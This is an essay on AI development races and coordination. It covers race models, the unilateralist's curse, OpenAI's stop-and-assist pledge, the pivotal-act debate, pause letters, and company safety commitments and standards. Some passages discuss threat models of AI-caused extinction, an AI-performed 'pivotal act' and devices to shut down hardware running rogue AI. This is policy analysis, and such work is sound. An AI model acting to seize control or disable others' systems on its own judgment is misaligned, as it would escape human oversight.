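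The case for holding the leader responsible for the outcome is weaker if several projects are close together. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019), by Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out the argument for expecting a close race in order to dispute it. According to that argument, big jumps in technology are rare and one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world. Progress would then resemble the Industrial Revolution, with rivals only slightly behind the leader and able to form coalitions against it. A careful leader in that world can make its own system safe but not anyone else's, so it fails the ability test on changing the outcome. It may also be unable to stay careful, because time spent on safety lets rivals catch up.

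### How a race uses up safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety such rivals would give up. Unlike the two-player game, in which each player either builds or passes, their model assumes that everybody builds and chooses only how carefully to do it.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a safety level between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

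Suppose that *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2, which means that skill can add twice as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution. Suppose also that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, however many rivals it has. If every team was completely safe before the cut, that is worth half a point to the team. The cut also adds a point of disaster risk, but the team causes that disaster only if it wins. With two teams, it wins half the time, so it loses half a point to the added risk and the cut gains it nothing. With five teams, it wins a fifth of the time, so the loss is only a fifth of a point and the cut leaves it better off. All five keep cutting until their safety level is 0.4, when winning is worth too little for a further cut to help. The chance of disaster is then 60%.

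The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for the same values of *e* and *μ*:

| Number of teams | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak drops precautions to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, because it has to beat a runner-up that may drop every precaution. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, for example, can choose a safety level of at most 0.3.

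More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and reducing the enmity between them. For five teams that know nothing, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. They are more cautious about secrecy, because teams that hide their progress may find it harder to trust one another enough to reach an agreement. Inspections could therefore help by showing whether a rival is keeping a promise, but they could also make things worse by revealing how close the rival is to winning. The model can't show which effect would be larger,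 because its teams make no agreements and all know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds.

### Well-meaning actors can still do harm

Having several capable projects would be a worry even if they weren't rivals. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can take an action that affects everybody. They showed that if each agent relies on their own judgment, somebody will take the action more often than is best.

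Suppose five companies could each publish an AI tool that would do more harm than good. Each studies the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. If only one company had the tool, the chance of publication would be 10%. With five companies judging independently, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, because the most optimistic company can publish even if the other four decide against it.

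A majority vote would reduce the chance of a wrong decision to below 1%. Giving every company a veto would make harmful publication rarer still, but if the tool were beneficial and each company had a 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful, at least one would block it 41% of the time. Voting helps much less when the companies make the same error, for instance because they all rely on the same faulty test.

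Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in these situations. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that breaking with the consensus has often been valuable, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record does not clearly support their principle. This objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to every scientific or political disagreement, but it is weaker when a mistake would be irreversible, since nobody can then learn from the dissenter's error.

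### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In April 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter included a commitment meant to address the worry about races. The company promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to start assisting it.

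The conditions of this commitment are vague. The Charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and says that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or say who decides whether a rival qualifies. By default OpenAI would decide, using whatever it could learn about the rival's unpublished work. Like the biologists of the 1970s, it might be tempted to think its own work safe and its rival's risky. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have influence, so the company was promising to stay near the front of the field while also promising to stop competing if the conditions were met.

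The promise would do the most good in a race between two teams. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with *e* at 1, *μ* at 2 and every capability known, the risk is 42% with two teams and disappears with one, because a team without rivals has no reason to neglect safety. Going from five teams to four lowers the risk only from 67% to 61%. Assisting the leader could reduce the risk further by widening its lead, but the remaining rivals would still be racing.

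There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. The closest it came was in November 2023, when directors who had just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly asked its rival Anthropic about a merger. That approach grew out of a dispute over OpenAI's leadership, and Anthropic declined. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had still listed the clause among the arrangements that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new statement of principles left the promise out. The Charter, which contains the clause, was still on the company's website that June.

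OpenAI could have carried out the promise, at least at first. Its board had the power to decide, and the Charter put its duty to humanity first. Stopping became harder after the company took outside investment in 2019, including $1 billion from Microsoft, and antitrust law might have complicated an agreement with a competitor. These obstacles were never tested, because nobody declared that the conditions had been met. The promise had no firm trigger and named no one to judge when it applied, so it could go unused for years without OpenAI clearly breaking it.

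### GPT-2 and the difficulty of setting a norm alone

In February 2019 OpenAI took a more modest step, which it could begin without anyone else's agreement. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model's fluent text for fake news, impersonation and spam. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and OpenAI at first released only a version with 124 million. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

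OpenAI wanted to gain time to study misuse and to start a discussion about when AI researchers should hold back their results. It acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the work. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could do the same and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. Whether or not their judgment was correct, this was a small example of the unilateralist's curse, because OpenAI's caution could last only until someone able to build the model disagreed.

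When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or the danger may have been small to begin with. The attempt to set a norm had mixed results. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a much larger successor, only through an interface it controlled, and several other developers also restricted access to their best models. But controlled access is also easier to charge for, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions were motivated by caution.

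In 2019, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto who also advised the company, published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, and identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely: developers trust one another, gain a lot if all of them cooperate, lose a lot if none does, lose little if they cooperate while others do not, and gain little if they exploit the others' restraint.

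Apart from trust, each condition corresponds to one of the four outcomes in a two-player game, so the list helps in choosing remedies. Shared safety research raises the gains from cooperating, penalties reduce the gains from cheating, and outside oversight builds trust by letting rivals check on one another. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended all of these. They also recommended correcting the belief that developers are in an all-or-nothing race, because a company that believes this will act accordingly. In their account, developers can change some of the payoffs themselves, unlike the helpless racers of the 2013 model, but no developer is the lone saviour of the early writing. Penalties and liability mostly need a government.

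### The dispute over a "pivotal act"

By 2022 several companies were building advanced AI, and Yudkowsky had become very pessimistic about all of them. He still thought humanity's survival would depend on what one project did. In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that the first project able to build AGI safely would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single action big enough to prevent anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world.

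Yudkowsky expected that within about two years of the first project reaching a dangerous capability, five others would have it too, and weaker ones would follow as chips and algorithms improved. He argued that if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay this, and that a weak, safe system built by the leader would not stop a careless project six months behind. He concluded that the leader would have to do something that stopped the others, and that any AI capable of that would be powerful enough to be dangerous. His example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train AI. He did not advocate this, but used it to show how drastic a sufficient act would have to be.

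Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, had attacked this idea two months earlier in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that the world could not let unsafe projects run indefinitely. He even favoured developing ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AI companies planning to do it themselves.

Critch argued that having such a plan would do harm long before anyone could carry it out. The company would have to hire people willing to sabotage or threaten others, and would struggle to trust them. Competitors would learn of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder. The 2013 model supports this part of the argument, since raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 among five uninformed teams triples the risk of disaster. When the time came to carry out the plan,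 the company would also feel pressure to act quickly, using an AI it could not be sure was reliable.

Critch also thought that even if somebody has to stop unsafe projects, it need not be the company that builds AGI first. Before AGI was built, companies would probably have systems surprising enough to convince influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published less than two weeks after Yudkowsky's essay, Critch called the alternative to a pivotal act a pivotal process. Several states and companies would each build part of a global defence, for example by securing the internet and installing devices that could shut down hardware running rogue AI. Critch admitted that this would mean solving very hard coordination problems, but considered it safer and more practical than leaving everything to one company.

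Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. A reader of Critch's first essay objected more bluntly that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another commenter added that each extra institution could slow the most careful project when it had the least time to spare.

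These replies expose a gap in Critch's case, but they do not make the pivotal act a workable request. A single company can make decisions, and it might change the outcome if its AI were powerful and obedient enough, but it has no legal right to destroy other people's computers. Yudkowsky himself thought nobody was on course to build an AI that could do so safely. States have the authority to close dangerous projects in their own territory, but in 2022 they had no common procedure for deciding to use it. Critch's answer to the shortage of time was to start persuading states before AGI existed, by showing them what the systems leading up to it could already do.

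## Open letters and the question of who "we" are, 2022 to 2025

Critch wanted to start persuading states early, but in 2022 many of the people most worried about AI thought a campaign to slow it down would backfire. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set out their reasons that August. He began by noting how odd it was that AI safety researchers went to the same parties as the people building AI, when environmentalists and oil companies are enemies. Safety advocates had also helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

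Alexander feared that a campaign to shame AI companies would hurt those three most, because they were the most capable of feeling shame. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. A law could also slow Facebook, but not China. He asked whether "we" would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up the dates, and admitted that a thirty-year delay might change the answer, because researchers could learn a lot about safety in that time.

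He also worried about losing the goodwill of the companies, which funded safety teams, gave them access to the latest models and might help draft regulation. A campaign against AI research could also turn students and academics against the safety field, which needed to recruit them. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* adds that the two groups were close in philosophy, since both hoped AI would help them reach a technological utopia.

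### Grace's objection to "we"

Katja Grace replied to Alexander in December 2022, in the same essay as her two-player game. She complained that when people discuss what "we" should do about AI, they usually mean the AI safety community, the United States, themselves, or themselves and their readers. When they find no good option for that group, they conclude that nobody can do anything. But somebody outside the group may have a good option, and the writer may be able to tell them about it.

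Her first example was the idea that slowing AI would betray AI researchers, who were friends of the safety community. Grace doubted that it would be a betrayal, because many AI researchers also thought the technology was dangerous and none of them had a moral right to endanger the world. Even if it were, many people outside the safety community also had a stake in the outcome, and they could campaign for a slowdown without betraying anyone because they weren't the researchers' friends.

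The second example was the claim that the United States could not restrain AI because China would "barge ahead". Grace pointed out that if this were true, China would be in an excellent position to reduce the danger by proposing that both countries slow down, because the United States would agree. She thought Americans overlooked this option because they assumed they could influence only their own country. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had written back, much as Americans did.

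Grace also argued that restraint does not always require a central agreement. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, even though they did not explicitly coordinate. She guessed that persuading the ten most important AI lab leaders would produce "a decent slow-down", but admitted she had little evidence.

Grace answers the charge of betrayal better than she answers Alexander's worry about who would take the lead. If a campaign slows only the more careful companies, the less careful ones gain, whoever runs the campaign. Her China example also has a gap, because even a government with the option to act would need some assurance about its rival, and each could go on waiting for the other.

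Other critics doubted that delay would help. They argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so developers might make a sudden and more dangerous leap when they resumed training. Regulation might also slow safety research as much as other AI work. Some readers objected that Grace had grouped very different actions under "slowing down AI". Her list ranged from declining to work on AI, which almost anyone can do, to restricting the supply of chips, which takes a government or a chip manufacturer.

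### Three public statements

Over the next three years, campaigners published three prominent statements that dealt with the question of "we" in different ways.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

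In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, as did the chief executives of the three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

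In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories ranging from the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and an adviser to the Pope.

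| Statement | Addressee | Action asked | Fallback | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | A moratorium imposed by governments | No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | None named | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | None | Political leaders took up the subject, and one quoted the statement in a major speech |
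| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None named | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | None | More than 134,000 people signed, but no state had enacted a prohibition by the end of 2025 |

### The pause letter and the labs

The Future of Life Institute wrote that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", yet it asked those leaders to decide first. It gave its reasons in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such models. It believed these labs would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

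The letter also tried to hold OpenAI to its statement from earlier in 2023 that "at some point" the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. It quoted the passage and added, "We agree. That point is now."

Under the ability test, each lab could decide to pause, but "all AI labs" had no procedure for deciding together. One lab's pause would not have stopped the others. *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments* supported better coordination but said that a pause by a few individual labs would probably have done harm. Antitrust law might have complicated an agreement among competitors, though a government order would have avoided that problem. No lab wanted a six-month delay, but Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, could plainly have survived one.

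The pause would not have burdened all companies equally. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis objected that the letter mainly targeted OpenAI, because other companies could keep improving their models until they matched GPT-4. The institute answered that six months was too short for others to catch up. That may be true, but OpenAI would still have lost part of its lead.

A verifiable pause also needed a clear limit. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute suggested measuring the computation used in training. But OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not have known whether a rival had exceeded it.

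The companies largely ignored the request. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, noted little response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google on the day after the letter came out. In April Altman said that the letter lacked technical nuance. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", but he did not present this as a response to the letter. In May Google released PaLM 2 and announced that it was training another model, Gemini. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk launched xAI, an AI company he had incorporated shortly before the letter appeared.

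Most of these releases complied with the letter, because PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 were generally weaker than GPT-4. Gemini most clearly went against the institute's request, since Google later reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it ran. OpenAI may have complied unintentionally for six months.

No lab could have brought about a pause by "all key actors" on its own, so inability explains part of the failure. But none of the leading labs publicly offered to pause if the others would, which suggests that they were also unwilling. A lab making that offer would have given up little if its rivals refused, and the offer would have tested the institute's belief that everyone was waiting for everyone else.

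The letter's fallback, a government moratorium, also had a weakness, because the letter named no government and set no deadline for the labs. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the Google Brain research team, agreed that a moratorium was unrealistic without government enforcement, but considered that a reason to reject the idea. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that letting governments pause technologies they do not understand is "awful innovation policy".

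### Yudkowsky turns to states

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. Nine months earlier, he had argued that humanity's survival would depend on what the first capable project did. In his *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) now called for states to stop every such project, including their own.

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large computer clusters used to train AI, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power allowed for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

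This follows from his view that nearly any project could kill everyone. If he is right, a voluntary pause that misses one project fails, and only states can compel the last holdout to stop. States also pass the first question of the ability test, but no single state could impose a worldwide ban. Attacking a country to enforce one would raise a serious legal problem, because the UN Charter forbids states to attack one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and a country that never joined the agreement would not have broken it.

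Readers argued about the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a post titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reproduced long extracts. One defender pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another reader replied that these cases were no guide to attacking China, because in both a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. A third thought the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%. By that reasoning, the states that would have to enforce the ban would need to be almost as certain of doom as Yudkowsky.

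### Responsibility for harm already done

Other critics thought the pause letter drew attention away from what companies were already doing. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In their reply, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) listed harms they said the letter ignored: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was spreading and reproducing oppression, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

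They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", because it treats the machine as the one that acts. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they wrote that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They saw the race to build larger models as a series of decisions driven by profit, so companies could decide differently and the law should make them. They wanted regulation to force companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them accountable for what their products did. They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions, but did not want to leave them to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley either. They wanted the people most affected, such as migrants, artists and gig workers, to have a say.

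The two sides agreed on more than their dispute suggested. The pause letter also called for liability, outside audits and ways to identify synthetic media, and the institute acknowledged present harms in its FAQs. They differed mainly over companies' obligations. The institute asked companies to stop building the next system, whereas Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to hold them accountable for systems they had already released. A government can hold one company accountable regardless of what its rivals do, so this approach does not depend on a joint pause.

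*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a related stereotype of the two camps, in which ethics researchers believe that people have a great deal of control over AI's effects and should answer for them, while safety researchers think economic competition puts part of the outcome beyond anyone's control. The essay rejects this stereotype as too simple. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. They found that ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms and safety papers more with anticipated risks, but researchers in both fields were concerned about transparency and inadequate governance.

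In experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This weakens the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, but it does not show whether the letter changed what legislators or research funders spent their time and money on, which also mattered to its critics.

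### Reasons to leave the actor out

The Center for AI Safety's statement did not ask anyone in particular to act. "Global priority" suggests that it was addressed to the whole world, which has no procedure for setting priorities, so the ability test cannot be applied. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was more specific in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, where he urged "the AI industry and governments around the world" to confront the risk.

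The center wanted the statement itself to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A minister who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of ridicule. A public list of respected signatories makes it easier to speak, because the minister can expect colleagues to have seen it too. Another hope, according to an announcement of the *Statement on AI Extinction*, was to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can discuss in public without seeming extreme.

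Naming an actor in such a letter can discourage people from signing. A demand addressed to labs might have put off their chief executives, and one addressed to Washington might have put off the Chinese and Russian academics who signed alongside an American congressman. Even the pause letter, which did name an addressee, served partly as a signal. Thirty-seven of the experts who signed it explained their reasons in interviews and questionnaires, and many of them neither expected nor wanted the pause. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to hurry regulators or inform the public.

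But a group can have common knowledge that its members are worried without knowing whether they would act. Suppose ten lab leaders would each stop training if they knew that the other nine would stop too. If all ten sign a statement that AI could cause extinction, each learns that the others are worried, but not that they would stop. They could learn this by each signing a commitment to pause if the others do. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran three of the companies best placed to reduce the risk, and they could sign the 2023 statement without promising to change anything.

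The superintelligence statement also named no actor, but none of those three chief executives signed it. Three statements are weak evidence, but they suggest that a demand for action deterred powerful people more than a named addressee did. If so, the superintelligence statement's organisers may have gained little by leaving the addressee out.

Prohibiting something normally takes a law, so the statement implied that governments must act, but it left open whether one country should go first or all should move together. A single state could pass a ban, at some cost to its industry, but could not stop work abroad. States acting together would need a treaty to set a common procedure, which they still lacked. The statement also did not specify who would judge when scientists had reached a consensus or the public had agreed. Its supporters differed on whether to call it a ban. Hardin quotes the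 institute's president, Max Tegmark, saying that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, insists that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

### Effects on opinion and policy

Ng thought the pause letter's proposal was ill-advised, but he conceded in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that its supporters had framed the public debate much better than optimists like him. In early April 2023, a YouGov poll found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov told respondents about the letter and its warnings before asking for their view, which may have raised the figure.

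Longer-running polls show a change in opinion but not its cause. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Both of the 2023 statements were published between those polls, but GPT-4 was also released then, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. The share was still about half in 2025.

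The institute's own 2025 poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone outside the 5% as an opponent of the race, including people with no opinion, so the 64% is a better measure of support for the statement.

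The evidence that politicians noticed is more direct. The institute reported that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had used the pause letter to urge its member states to adopt its ethical principles for AI faster. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law answered the letter publicly. They found parts of it alarmist but shared some of the concerns it raised, promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI and called for a world summit. In December 2022 EU governments had already proposed that the law cover general-purpose systems, so the letter probably added urgency to work that was under way.

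That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament. Britain had announced a summit on AI safety in June, eight days after the sentence appeared. But Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in the week before its release, so their private access to him may have mattered as much as their signatures.

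## Joint company promises and technical standards, 2023 to 2026

Governments that took up AI safety in 2023 often began by asking several companies at once for promises. This suited both sides, because governments did not have to pass laws and each company could commit without being the first. But the industry has no board or voting process, and it cannot compel a company that stays away. A president who asks the industry to test its models is therefore asking each company separately, hoping that each will agree more readily if the others do.

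Three arrangements have substituted for the missing decision procedure. A government can collect companies' signatures on a list of promises, but each company answers only for itself. Companies can form a trade body, which can make decisions only for its members and only as far as they allow. Companies can also send experts to a standards body, which holds formal votes, but nobody has to follow the documents it produces until a customer, court or legislature requires it.

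### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. They promised to attack their own models to look for dangerous abilities and let outsiders do the same, to share information about risks, and to protect their unreleased *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also agreed to reward people who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

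The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that was a year behind OpenAI could have signed it without having to apply the commitments to its next model. The September version closed this gap by covering any new model more powerful than the company's own best one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept the eight promises. They used the promises' wording to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues.

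The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, it cannot exceed 21%.) The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they were sharing private information with the government. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to market them.

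A company could score low without breaking its promises, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, and a company may have sensible reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. OpenAI might have done most of those 25 things without the promises, so its high score doesn't show that they changed its behaviour. Some promises were too vague to test properly. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues criticised the White House for creating no mechanism to monitor the promises, and recommended that future signatories report publicly on what they have done.

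### Seoul and the promise to stop

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a stronger joint promise. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a risk below its threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this, so anyone could check by then whether the document existed.

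Four more companies signed later. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories published a framework. Six published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same total for November 2025, nine months after the deadline, and counts the other eight companies, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken their promise. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

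Publishing a framework also did not guarantee good practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to Mistral and to xAI, which had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Much of the shortfall was avoidable, since a company that copied the best practice of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%.

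The promise to stop became much weaker when companies turned it into policy. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision. Several measured a model's risk relative to the risk that competitors' models already added. If every company may match the risk its rivals take, one company's lapse allows the others to take more risk too.

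### What the Frontier Model Forum can require

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit trade association, in the same month as the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum can decide whom to admit, and it expects members to develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety. It funds research and publishes technical reports, some on how to write the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

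The forum is useful for spreading knowledge among companies that want it, but it has no public power to inspect a member's models, fine a member or block a release. A company that ignored its advice would risk little more than its membership, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can agree to hold products back.

The forum's members averaged 74% in the study by Wang and colleagues, compared with 41% for non-members. But all six members were also among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments, and they included most of the richest companies. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. Membership itself also helped companies earn one of the 30 points, which was given for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. The scores can't show whether the forum improved its members or attracted companies that were already more careful.

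### How a technical standard gains force

Standards bodies are the closest thing an industry has to a procedure for making joint decisions. National standards bodies vote on each draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on the public, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. An outside certifier can then inspect and certify the company.

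The standard covers how a company manages its AI but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. In principle, a company could follow every procedure, conclude that a risk was acceptable and release a model that most experts would want withheld. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, but an outsider can learn little from that alone about whether its models are safe.

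ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but customers, courts and legislators can give companies reasons to adopt it. A large customer can refuse to buy from suppliers without a certificate, and a court can treat a recognised standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Legislators can also refer to the standard in law. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, named it as one of the frameworks a company could use for its risk management.

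The European Union gives some standards a stronger legal role. Under its AI Act, the European Commission asks two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the law's general requirements into technical detail. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. A company may use another method but must then show that it meets those requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for this purpose because it mainly covers how an organisation is managed, while the Act aims to protect the safety and rights of people affected by a particular product.

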